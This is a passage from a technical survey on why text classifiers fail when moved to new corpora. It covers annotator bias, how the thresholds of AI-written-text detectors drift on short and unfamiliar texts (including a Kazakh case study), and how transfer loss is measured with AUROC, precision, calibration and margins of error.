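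Schmaltz considers an alternative that needs no new texts, which is to find the training examples whose internal vectors are closest to the one behind each decision. Almohaimeed and colleagues selected suspect training texts in much the same way. As with sorting errors into groups, a close match suggests what the classifier has learned but does not prove it.

When a classifier is transferred to short comments, a developer can edit the target texts and choose edits that test the suspected cue. Reversing the opinion while keeping the length tests whether the classifier's decision depends on the opinion. Adding a neutral sentence such as "I saw it on Tuesday" tests whether length alone changes the decision. Reviewers should also judge the edited comments blind, because changing even one word in a six-word comment can make it unclear or shift its meaning more than the editor intended.

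### Reviewers who see an answer, and reviewers who disagree

Step 3 of the procedure hides the existing answers because people may accept an answer they would not have given themselves. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022) asked paid online workers to check links between names in a text and Wikipedia pages. Some links came from the datasets' own annotations and some from two automatic systems. The workers could accept a link, find a better page or remove the link. They accepted the systems' links about as often as the datasets' links, and sometimes more often, although the systems scored far lower against the datasets' annotations.

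One of the systems was trained on the AIDA dataset, and five of the eight test sets came from other collections, so part of the evidence is out-of-domain. It suggests that the official annotations missed many acceptable answers. But accepting a link took less effort than searching for a better one, and Ding and colleagues had no control group choosing links without seeing a suggestion. The workers may therefore have accepted weak links from every source. The comparison between systems and official annotations is fairer than the acceptance rates, because the workers checked all the links in the same way.

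Larson and Leach's annotators also knew the given label, since each batch contained pages from one category and the annotators were asked whether the pages belonged there. If that made them more inclined to answer "yes", the true error rate is above 10.5%. Nahum and colleagues hid both answers, which is a better design, but their reviewers judged only disputed examples. Mixing in undisputed examples prevents reviewers from assuming that something is wrong with every text.

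Reviewers can still disagree when the answers are hidden from them. Nahum and colleagues' two reviewers, who knew the task well, agreed on 75.7% of the disputed examples, a kappa of only 0.486. After discussion, kappa rose to 0.851. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also let the more insistent reviewer win, so both figures are worth publishing. On the same task, lightly screened online workers reached a kappa of 0.074, hardly better than chance, so relabelling with them would have added more errors than it removed.

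Some disagreement remains because the text supports more than one reading. If five careful reviewers split three to two on a comment, even the best classifier will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer only 60% of the time. Giving the comment a single label makes that disagreement look like classifier error. A fairer report would give the number of reviewers behind each label and the classifier's accuracy on unanimous and divided texts separately. Breaking down the divided and undecidable texts by length would also show whether short comments are harder only for the classifier or for reviewers too.

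## Detectors of AI-written text: a fixed threshold meets short and unfamiliar texts

Detectors of AI-written text are two-class classifiers, with text written by a language model as the positive class. Schools, publishers and review sites run them on writing that can differ from the training texts in author, subject and length, and a false positive can lead to an accusation against the writer. Their errors are easier to verify than those of hate-speech or sentiment classifiers. Apart from some machine translation, any text published before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was almost certainly written by a person, so researchers can count false positives without having people judge each text again.

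*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. These results may not hold for current detectors.

### Trained classifiers and averaged scores

Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and machine texts to tell the two apart. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes the commercial detector Pangram as a transformer classifier, while its competitor GPTZero runs a classifier on each sentence of a document.

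Other detectors need no labelled training texts. They run an existing language model over the text, compute a number for each token, and average these numbers. The log-likelihood detector averages the tokens' log-probabilities, because language models tend to choose tokens that are also probable under other language models. Log-rank uses each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. Sun and Cai (2026) point out in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* that such methods compress all the token probabilities in a text into one or a few scores. These methods still need a threshold, which someone has to set on texts from a particular corpus.

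In *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of detector on academic abstracts, news, stories and reviews. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an average F1 of 99.8 on the kind of text it was trained on and 77.4 on the other three. Fast-DetectGPT, a score-based detector trained only by choosing a threshold, had averages of 48.1 and 48.4, so it did no worse on unfamiliar kinds of text but scored far below RoBERTa on both.

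Text length also affected the two kinds differently. With training texts of 160 to 180 words, the score-based detectors improved steadily as the test texts got longer, while the fine-tuned classifiers improved rapidly up to the training length and then declined slightly. Score-based detectors average over tokens, so more tokens make their scores more reliable, whereas a trained classifier also depends on how well the test lengths match its training data. Even so, when *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut essays of about 300 words to as few as 50, every detector ranked the texts less well, but a trained RoBERTa classifier lost the least.

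### How a threshold drifts as texts get shorter

For averaged scores, part of the effect of length follows from simple statistics. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for it. Take a score that is higher for machine text, and let the per-token numbers in human text have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The average over n tokens then has standard deviation σ₀/√(ρn), where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for neighbouring tokens not being independent. To get a false-positive rate α on human texts of length n₀, the developer sets the threshold at

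τ = μ₀ + z·σ₀/√(ρn₀)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a share α of a normal distribution exceeds. For 1%, z is 2.326.

In shorter texts, the threshold is still the same distance above μ₀, but the scores vary more around μ₀. Dividing that distance by the new standard deviation, σ₀/√(ρn), gives z√(n/n₀). The false-positive rate at length n is therefore

α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

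where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. Both σ₀ and ρ have cancelled out, so the result is the same for any averaged score whose human mean does not change with length.

| Length of text | Threshold, in standard deviations above the human mean | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| n₀ | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| n₀/2 | 1.64 | 5.0% |
| n₀/4 | 1.16 | 12.2% |
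| n₀/20 | 0.52 | 30.1% |

The false-positive rate approaches 50% as texts get shorter. In a simulation with the threshold set at 200 tokens, Janga and Zhan measured a false-positive rate of 29.5% at 10 tokens. The same threshold flagged 52.5% of simulated machine texts of that length, so a flag on a very short text was weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

### When the human average moves too

In real text, the human mean can itself depend on length. Writing it as μ₀(n) adds a second term:

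α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn)·(μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n))/σ₀)

If short human texts score lower on average than long ones, the second term is positive and the false-positive rate falls. It can fall below the rate the developer set.

Janga and Zhan found both patterns in real detectors. They took human texts from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, cut them to between 10 and 200 tokens, and set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate at 200 tokens. The table shows the share of human texts each detector flagged at that threshold.

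| Tokens | Binoculars | Log-likelihood | Log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 5.4% |

The human mean for Binoculars was 0.899 at every length, so the simpler formula applies and gives 36% at 10 tokens. Using the measured spread of the scores at each length gives 29%, almost exactly the observed rate.

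The mean log-likelihood of human texts fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, probably because a language model has little context at the start of a text and so gives the first tokens low probabilities whoever wrote them. The standard deviation grew from 0.42 to 1.37, but not enough to offset the lower mean. The threshold of about −2.77 was nearly two standard deviations above the mean for 10-token texts, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 2.5%. The measured rate was 1.0%. A developer who knew only that both detectors had a 5% false-positive rate on long texts could not have predicted that one would flag far more short human texts and the other far fewer.

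Some of the change in the table may come from the mix of texts rather than their length. Few AG News articles reach 200 tokens, so news made up 2.5% of the 200-token texts but a third of the texts at every other length. At 50 tokens, with a threshold set for that length, log-likelihood flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia texts but 0.8% of news texts. The larger share of news probably accounts for part of log-likelihood's low rate on short texts. The mix may also help explain why Binoculars reached 19.1% at 100 tokens, where the formula gives 12.2%.

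### How many tokens a detector needs

Resetting the threshold for short texts can restore the intended false-positive rate, but it does not make human and machine scores easier to separate. To catch a share 1 − β of machine texts, the threshold must lie far enough below their mean μ₁ as well as far enough above μ₀. The gap between the two means must therefore cover both distances:

μ₁ − μ₀ ≥ (z_α·σ₀ + z_β·σ₁)/√(ρn)

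Here σ₁ is the standard deviation for machine tokens, z_α is the z used above, and z_β is the corresponding value for the share of machine texts missed. Solving for n gives Janga and Zhan's minimum length:

n* = (1/ρ)·((z_α·σ₀ + z_β·σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))²

In the simulation, both standard deviations are 1, the gap is 0.25 and ρ is 0.54. With these values, a detector needs 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of tokens needed.

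Using the real log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens, the formula gives a required length of about 1,100 tokens for 80% detection at a 5% false-positive rate. This is a rough extrapolation because the formula assumes that the means and per-token standard deviations do not change with length. The gap between the human and machine means grew from 0.13 at 10 tokens to 0.46 at 200, and the same calculation from the 10-token scores would give about 6,000 tokens. If the gap keeps growing beyond 200 tokens, the required length could be below 1,100 tokens, but Janga and Zhan did not test longer texts.

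The minimum length also depends on the score used. Sun and Cai fed many token probabilities into a regression instead of averaging them into one score. They tested it on pairs of human and GPT-4o passages, cutting both passages in each pair to the same length so that the regression could not use length as a cue. Its AUROC was between 0.985 and 0.996, compared with 0.64 to 0.82 for a plain likelihood score, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. Most of these passages were about 150 words long, and the regression had trained on the same four kinds of text, so its performance on one-line texts from elsewhere is unknown.

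### Thresholds by length, and abstention

To keep the false-positive rate constant, a developer can set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) had already proposed this, using a method called conformal prediction. For a new text x, the developer compares its score with those of m human texts of similar length and computes

p(x) = (1 + number of human texts that score at least as high as x)/(m + 1)

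The detector flags a text x if p(x) is at most the chosen rate. With 999 human texts and a rate of 5%, it flags x only if at most 49 of the human texts score at least as high as x. If x is human writing from the same source as those texts, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance of a false positive is at most 5%. This holds even if the scores are not normally distributed, which matters for Binoculars because its human scores are skewed.

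Averaged over 300 random divisions of the data, Janga and Zhan's false-positive rates were between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. The rate from a single set of human texts can still differ noticeably from these averages. For log-likelihood, the actual rate usually lay between 1.9% and 9.8% with 100 texts of 50 tokens, and between 4.3% and 6.0% with 1,500 such texts.

The length ranges also have to be narrow. With one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human texts at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100, while log-likelihood flagged 2.1% at 10 tokens and 8.3% at 100.

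With length-specific thresholds, the detectors caught few short machine texts.

| Tokens | Machine texts caught by Binoculars | Machine texts caught by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

On 10-token texts, the log-likelihood detector flagged a slightly smaller share of machine texts than of human ones, so its flags were not evidence of machine authorship. Janga and Zhan therefore let the detector abstain. The developer measures the true-positive rate in each length range on a separate set of machine texts, calculates a confidence interval, and chooses a minimum acceptable rate. If the upper end of the interval is below that minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the range. Because this decision depends only on length and not on the text's score, abstaining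 does not affect the false-positive guarantee for the remaining texts.

With a minimum of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length tested. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars returned verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With a minimum of 30%, all three returned verdicts at 200 tokens but not at shorter lengths.

Setting thresholds by length doesn't solve the problem of an unfamiliar corpus. The 5% rate holds only for the mixture of sources on which the developer set the threshold. A detector that meets this rate on the mixture has rates of 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news. To set its threshold, a school would need human-written texts of the right length from students like its own.

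### A Kazakh test of trained detectors

Janga and Zhan did not test fine-tuned classifiers, for which no comparable formula exists. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested them for Kazakh. The study collected 3,811 human passages that predate ChatGPT, taken from encyclopedia articles, news, other web pages and student essays. It also collected 5,597 passages from nine generators, and some of these passages were partly human-written or translated.

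Ozaman first tested five publicly downloadable detectors trained on English. The table gives the share of human-written passages they flagged at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Full passages | Passages cut to 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shortening the passages more than tripled Fakespot's false-positive rate and cut TMR's by more than four fifths. HC3 flagged no passages, human or machine. A better threshold would not have helped, because none of the five detectors had an AUROC above 0.65. None caught more than 1.3% of machine passages at thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on a separate set of human-written Kazakh texts.

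Ozaman then fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on the Kazakh data and tested it on passages about other topics. The model had an AUROC of 0.998, and at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged all machine passages from the four generators in its training data. It also flagged 7.6% of the human passages, and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. XLM-RoBERTa also had an AUROC of 0.998, with false-positive rates of 9.9% on the uncut passages and 21.1% on the cut ones.

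The near-perfect ranking partly reflects how Ozaman assembled the corpus. The human passages are extracts from published pages, while the machine passages are complete compositions. A simple classifier that used 23 surface statistics, such as sentence length and the frequency of digits and punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.979. In the test set, 86% of the human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of the machine passages. Ozaman therefore treats the AUROC as an upper limit for real submissions.

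### Why the short excerpts looked machine-written

The generators wrote less than Ozaman had asked for. The median length was 153 words for machine passages and 175 for human ones, and 18.5% of machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human ones. In a set with equal numbers of both, about 97% of passages below 120 words would be machine-written. A classifier trained on such data can use shortness as a sign of machine authorship, much as RoBERTa used length when Baillargeon and Lamontagne deliberately made it predict the label.

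A further experiment fits this explanation. Ozaman added training texts from two models built for Kazakh, KazLLM and Sherkala. Sherkala's texts were the shortest of all, with 64.4% under 120 words. At the 0.5 threshold, the retrained classifier flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts as AI-written. Length may not be the only cause, because these two models' writing also resembles human Kazakh more closely in other ways.

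To try to remove the length cue during training, Ozaman cut half of the human passages to lengths typical of the machine ones and reduced 15% of both classes to excerpts of 40 to 120 words. The experiment used a version of mDeBERTa trained on both Cyrillic and Latin text, because Kazakh is moving from the Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet. Length matching lowered the model's false-positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2% at the 0.5 threshold, which still leaves about one in eight human excerpts wrongly flagged.

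Changing the threshold had a larger effect. Ozaman set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on 391 human-written passages about topics the classifier had not trained on. The full-length threshold uses whole passages, and each length-specific threshold uses the same passages cut to that length.

| Training | Threshold | Human passages flagged | 50-word human excerpts flagged | 50-word machine excerpts caught |
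|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 99.5% |
| Original | full-length | 0.8% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| Both alphabets | full-length | 0.8% | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| Both alphabets, lengths matched | full-length | 1.9% | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Both alphabets, lengths matched | length-specific | 1.9% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

Each version that brought the false-positive rate on 50-word excerpts close to 1% missed about a third of the machine-written excerpts. Length-specific thresholds without length-matched training did slightly better, flagging 1.5% of human-written excerpts and catching 79.4% of machine-written ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from the thresholds. The rise from 0.8% to 1.9% on full passages may be due to chance. When Ozaman repeated the comparison on the 391 passages, setting the thresholds on some topics and testing on another, the rate barely changed.

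The results also depended on the random seed. At the full-length threshold, three runs of the both-alphabets version caught between 32.4% and 99.7% of full machine passages from the familiar generators. The classifier gave many machine passages and a few human ones almost the same score, just below 1, so a tiny change in the threshold could determine whether it caught those machine passages. Ozaman therefore averaged the scores of three runs in all the results above. In a final check of 52 human passages, a native speaker judged only 33 to be normal, complete Kazakh text, so the false-positive rates apply to web text as found, not to clean student writing.

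### Cut texts and naturally short ones

Ozaman, like Janga and Zhan, made short texts by cutting longer ones. This isolates length well, because the same author and subject appear at every length. But the first 50 words of an encyclopedia article usually define a term and then break off, whereas a complete 50-word answer has a beginning and an end. Ozaman also discarded machine texts under 60 words and kept almost no human passages under 120, so every text in the 50-word tests was originally longer.

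Some of the machine texts were short enough for the length-specific thresholds to apply without cutting. On full outputs, these thresholds lowered detection from 99.8% to 98.7% for the familiar generators, from 48.2% to 45.9% for KazLLM and from 69.3% to 61.3% for Sherkala. Sherkala's texts were short, yet the classifier missed nearly a third of them even with the full-length threshold, which suggests that shortness alone does not make it flag a text as machine-written. Measuring the false-positive rate on one-line comments requires comments that people originally wrote as one line.

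Ozaman's released detector combines the length-matched classifier with Binoculars and flags a text if either score exceeds its threshold. It flagged 0.9% of human passages and 1.0% of 50-word human excerpts, but only 41.1% of 50-word machine excerpts. Ozaman chose this combination after seeing test results and regards the rates from the 391 passages, 1.5% and 2.3%, as less biased.

### When short machine texts look human

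An earlier experiment produced the opposite error. For *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2023) built a collection called HC-Var, which includes reviews that they asked ChatGPT to write in 50, 100 or 200 words. They also made a second set of reviews with the same prompts but no length instruction, and these were much longer than the human reviews.

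They trained one RoBERTa classifier on each version. The classifier trained without length instructions tended to label short ChatGPT reviews as human. The one trained on reviews of specified lengths made this mistake far less often. Only the ChatGPT part of the training data differed, so the experiment is good evidence that the training data caused the error. However, a model asked for only 50 words may also write in a different style, so the instructions may have changed more than length.

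Xu and colleagues explain the error with a model in two dimensions. Let x₁ measure genuine signs of machine authorship, and let x₂ be a text's length relative to the average human training text. Human texts form a round cloud centred on (0, 0), and machine texts form an equally wide one centred on (a, b). The classifier with the fewest errors draws its boundary halfway between the centres, so it flags a text when

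a·x₁ + b·x₂ > (a² + b²)/2

If machine and human texts have the same average length, b is 0 and length has no effect. The table shows two other cases with invented numbers.

| Machine texts in training | Rule for flagging | New text | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer: (1, 2) | x₁ + 2x₂ > 2.5 | machine text of average human length, (1, 0) | 1 | **human** |
| Shorter: (1, −2) | x₁ − 2x₂ > 2.5 | short human text, (0, −2) | 4 | **machine** |

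The first row is for the ChatGPT reviews written without a length instruction, and the second is for the Kazakh data. Both classifiers would label nearly every text from their own source corpus correctly if the clouds were narrow enough. Which way they err on short texts depends on which class had shorter texts in the source corpus.

Sentence length can also be a cue. Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023), in *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, looked for the point in a ten-sentence passage where the text switched from human-written to ChatGPT-generated. A classifier given only the sentence lengths found the exact point in 25.7% of passages, compared with 13.8% for always giving the most common answer.

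### Sorting errors by length

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of the texts their detector got right and wrong, using 10,000 test texts from COLING 2025, a shared detection task. Their detector was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used 30 linguistic features instead of a pretrained language model.

| Outcome | Texts | Mean words | Median words | Median paragraphs |
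|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged | 2,753 | 221 | 171 | 1 |
| Human, not flagged | 967 | 421 | 212 | 17 |
| Machine, caught | 6,141 | 243 | 198 | 1 |
| Machine, missed | 139 | 177 | 183 | 3 |

The detector flagged 74% of the human texts as machine-written. The flagged texts were on average about half as long as the other human texts, but the medians differed much less, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. The most common length was 34 words among the flagged human texts and 14 among the machine texts the detector missed. Very short texts evidently caused both kinds of error.

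Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that linguistic features become unreliable below a minimum length, and they recommend not classifying shorter texts. Their table supports formatting as an explanation at least as well. The detector relied most on the number of paragraphs and treated single-paragraph texts as machine-written. Short texts usually have few paragraphs, so some errors that seem to come from length may come from formatting. Separating the two would require comparing human texts that have the same length but different numbers of paragraphs. The average length of the misclassified texts also does not give the false-positive rate at any particular length. Calculating that rate requires the number of human texts in each length range.

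### Commercial detectors

At least one detector has worked well on short texts. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested commercial and open-source detectors on several kinds of writing, which according to Chicago Booth ranged from novel excerpts and résumés of about 1,000 words to passages of under 50. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* reports that Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% even on short texts. GPTZero and OriginalityAI had false-positive rates of 1% or less on longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones. Open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to BFI's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

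Pangram's results seem to conflict with *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which describes extremely short texts as an unsolved problem for all existing detectors. "Short" may mean different lengths in the two works, and Pangram's training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the test texts resembled them. Ozaman tested no commercial detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero did not list Kazakh among their supported languages.

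How often a detector wrongly flags human writing depends on how its users read the output. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident verdicts and also counted the label "mixed" as AI use. The rates were higher still per applicant, because each applicant had submitted several essays and one false flag was enough. If few applicants use AI, many of the flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low.

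Researchers who apply detectors to social media often avoid short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which estimates how much machine-written text appears on Reddit, counts only posts and comments of at least 250 tokens and sets the threshold at 0.99. These choices lower the risk of false positives, but the estimates cover only the longer texts on the site.

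## How transfer failures are measured and reported

Transfer studies measure performance loss with different metrics and against different baselines, and either choice can make the same classifier look robust or fragile. The hate-speech comparisons mostly use AUROC or macro-F1, the film-review experiments use accuracy, and the tests of AI-text detectors use false-positive rates.

### Two baselines for one score

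Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews labels 92% of held-out reviews correctly, but only 80% of the comments on a streaming site. A second classifier of the same design, trained on comments from the site, gets 83% of the same comments right. Calderon, Oved and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, compare the transferred score with both of the others:

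source drop = 92 − 80 = 12 points

target drop = 83 − 80 = 3 points

The target drop suggests that the comments are hard to classify and that training on them would gain little, whereas the source drop alone would suggest that the classifier transfers badly. The two drops differ by 9 points because a classifier trained and tested on the source corpus scores 92, while one trained and tested on the comments scores 83. The transferred score cancels out of this difference, so the 9 points don't measure transfer.

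Either drop can be positive without the other, as these invented scores show.

| Source in-domain | Transferred | Target in-domain | Source drop | Target drop | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 80 | 83 | 12 | 3 | some loss, mostly a harder corpus |
| 92 | 80 | 78 | 12 | −2 | a harder corpus, no loss from transfer |
| 80 | 84 | 90 | −4 | 6 | an easier corpus that hides a loss |
| 80 | 84 | 82 | −4 | −2 | no loss on either measure |

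Gemma's transfer from Measuring Hate Speech to Stormfront is a real case of the third row.

Calderon and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on the source drop alone. They measured both drops over more than 14,000 shifts in seven language tasks. When the models were fine-tuned, both drops were positive in over half of the shifts for most tasks. They also found that a large source drop often came from moving to a harder corpus. Counting only whether each drop is positive understates how often the two measures lead to different conclusions, because drops of 12 and 3 points count as agreement.

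The mean source drop and the mean target drop are equal when a study averages over every ordered pair of corpora. If the comment-trained classifier scores 88% on the reviews, its source drop is 83 − 88 = −5 and its target drop is 92 − 88 = 4, but over both directions the source drops add up to 7 and so do the target drops. The study therefore has to publish the results of individual transfers for readers to see which corpora are simply hard.

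The target drop is also flawed, because it depends on how much target data the second classifier was trained on. If that classifier scores 83% when trained on 2,000 comments and would score 88% with 20,000, the larger training set would raise the target drop from 3 to 8 points without any change to the transferred classifier. The second classifier may also have learned the target corpus's shortcuts and its annotators' mistakes, as one probably did in Nahum and colleagues' study. Part of the target drop then comes from the second classifier reproducing those mistakes.

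Training a classifier on the target corpus to estimate how hard its texts are is also expensive, because it takes enough labelled texts for training as well as testing. A developer who can't afford this can instead measure how often people agree with the given labels on the same texts.

### What each measure hides

A difference in class balance alone can make a classifier appear to fail. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of positive texts and 5% of negative texts in each of two corpora of 2,000 texts, but one corpus has 1,000 positive texts and the other has 100. Its precision is about 95% on the first corpus and 49% on the second.

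| | Half positive | One in twenty positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Negative texts flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 94.7% | 48.6% |
| F1 | 92.3% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that never flags anything | 50.0% | 95.0% |

On the second corpus, the classifier's precision is 46 percentage points lower and its F1 is 29 points lower, while its accuracy is 2 points higher, even though its error rate on each class is unchanged. Its accuracy there is slightly lower than that of a program that labels every text negative. To reach 90% precision on this corpus while still catching 90 of the 100 positive texts, the classifier could flag at most 10 of the 1,900 negative texts, a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

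The general formula, with π for the share of positive texts, is

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With it, a researcher can correct F1 for class balance, as in the case of Ren and colleagues' scores, by comparing the observed F1 with the one that the in-domain rates would give at the target's class balance. If the observed F1 in the second corpus were 55%, the fall from 92% would be 37 points, of which class balance would account for 29.

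Accuracy also doesn't show which class the errors fall in. Suppose the streaming site's test contains 200 comments, 140 favourable and 60 unfavourable. The review-trained classifier labels 128 of the favourable comments and 32 of the unfavourable ones correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, but it labels almost half of the unfavourable comments as favourable. F1 for the favourable class is 86% and doesn't reveal this either, since it ignores correctly labelled unfavourable comments. Macro-F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores, is 74%.

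AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the class balance, so it is suitable for testing whether a classifier still ranks texts well on another corpus. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Take two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.95. The first ranks 90% of machine-written texts above every human text and scatters the other 10% at random among the human texts. The second ranks 5% of human texts above every machine text and the rest below. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detects about 90% of machine texts and the second detects none, because the threshold that flags 1% of human texts is above the score of every machine text.

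Users experience the error rates at a fixed threshold, but these rates do not show whether another threshold would have worked. Reporting AUROC alongside them helps to locate the fault. If AUROC holds steady and the false-positive rate jumps, as happened with Ozaman's classifiers, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC falls, no threshold will restore the old performance. Picking the best threshold on the target test set and reporting accuracy on the same texts overestimates that accuracy, so developers need separate labelled target texts for choosing the threshold.

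Calibration error measures whether the scores can serve as probabilities. The usual version sorts texts into groups with similar scores, compares each group's average score with its actual share of positive texts, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A classifier with a low calibration error can still be useless. If 30% of the texts are positive and every text scores 0.3, the error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5. Opposite errors within a group can also cancel. Suppose equal numbers of short and long texts score 0.7, but 50% of the short ones and 90% of the long ones are positive. The group as a whole is 70% positive, so it looks perfectly calibrated.

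Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, can improve calibration without changing AUROC or accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. It divides the numbers that enter the softmax function by a constant T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, but the texts stay in the same order and no score crosses 0.5. Developers normally choose T on held-out source texts, which doesn't guarantee that the scores will be calibrated on the target.

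### How much a small test can establish

Target tests are often small because somebody has to label the texts. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly drawn texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n)

A classifier that scores 80% on a sample of 200 texts has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes 800 texts, and reducing it to one point takes more than 6,000.

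The source drop of 12 points is larger than its margin of error. If the in-domain test is large, that margin is also about 5.5 points, so the drop is between about 6 and 18 points. The target drop of 3 points could be due to chance. Both classifiers labelled the same 200 comments, so only the comments that exactly one of them got right affect the difference. If the comment-trained classifier alone was right on 16 comments and the review-trained one alone on 10, the difference is 6 comments, or 3 points, with a margin of 5 points either way, so the review-trained classifier could be slightly better.

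Rates within one class are even less certain, because they are calculated from only the texts in that class. The false-positive rate on the 60 unfavourable comments is 47%, give or take 13 points. If one in twenty texts is positive, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten positives, and a classifier that detects nine of those ten could have a true-positive rate anywhere between 60% and 98%. A detector that flags none of 300 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of 1%.

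These margins describe one trained classifier. Retraining with another random seed gives a different one, and McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs show that the differences can be far larger on unfamiliar texts than in-domain. Suppose five runs score 80%, 74%, 83%, 79% and 84% on the comments. The mean is 80%, with a margin of about 5 points for the variation between runs. Comparing two training methods requires that mean, but someone who plans to install a single run needs that run's score. Because the scores range from 74% to 84%, the next retraining may not do as well. More runs do not make up for a small test set, since all five classifiers are tested on the same 200 comments and any oddity in the sample affects them all.

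If a researcher trains a classifier five times and reports the run that scored best on the target corpus, that score is biased upwards, and the target labels have in effect become part of the training. Choosing the run by in-domain score avoids this bias but may do little to find the run that transfers best.

### Results by length band

An overall score can combine good results on long texts with poor ones on short texts. If 50 of the 200 comments are under ten words, the classifier might get 31 of those right (62%) and 129 of the other 150 (86%), which again gives 80% overall. On another site, where 90% of comments are under ten words, the same accuracy at each length would give 64% overall. Readers need the results by length to make this calculation for other mixes of lengths, and it holds only if accuracy within each length band carries over.

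With only 50 texts, the 62% has a margin of error of more than 13 points. When short texts are rare in the sample but common in intended use, the researcher should therefore draw a fixed number of texts from each length band, then weight the results by each band's share of the target corpus.

AUROC should also be broken down by length. Suppose a classifier gives long favourable comments a score of 0.9 and long unfavourable ones 0.6, but gives short favourable comments 0.5 and short unfavourable ones 0.2. The ranking is perfect within each length band. If the four groups are equally large, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because every short favourable comment scores below every long unfavourable one. Pooling can also make AUROC too high, for instance when most short texts are negative and the classifier gives all short texts low scores.

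*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examines how well average accuracy represents performance on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 language models. It splits each benchmark into groups of questions on which a model behaves similarly, then measures how evenly performance is spread over the groups with a score between 0 and 1, called Harmony. Removing some of the over-represented questions barely changed average accuracy on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed it significantly on those with low Harmony. The average on low-Harmony benchmarks therefore depended heavily on how many questions of each kind they included.

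One recommendation is to publish Harmony beside the average, but when there are only a few length bands, the results for each band are more informative. Harmony also falls when the bands differ in size, even if accuracy is the same in each. With two equally accurate bands that hold 90% and 10% of the texts, it is only 0.47.

### Predicting the loss without target labels

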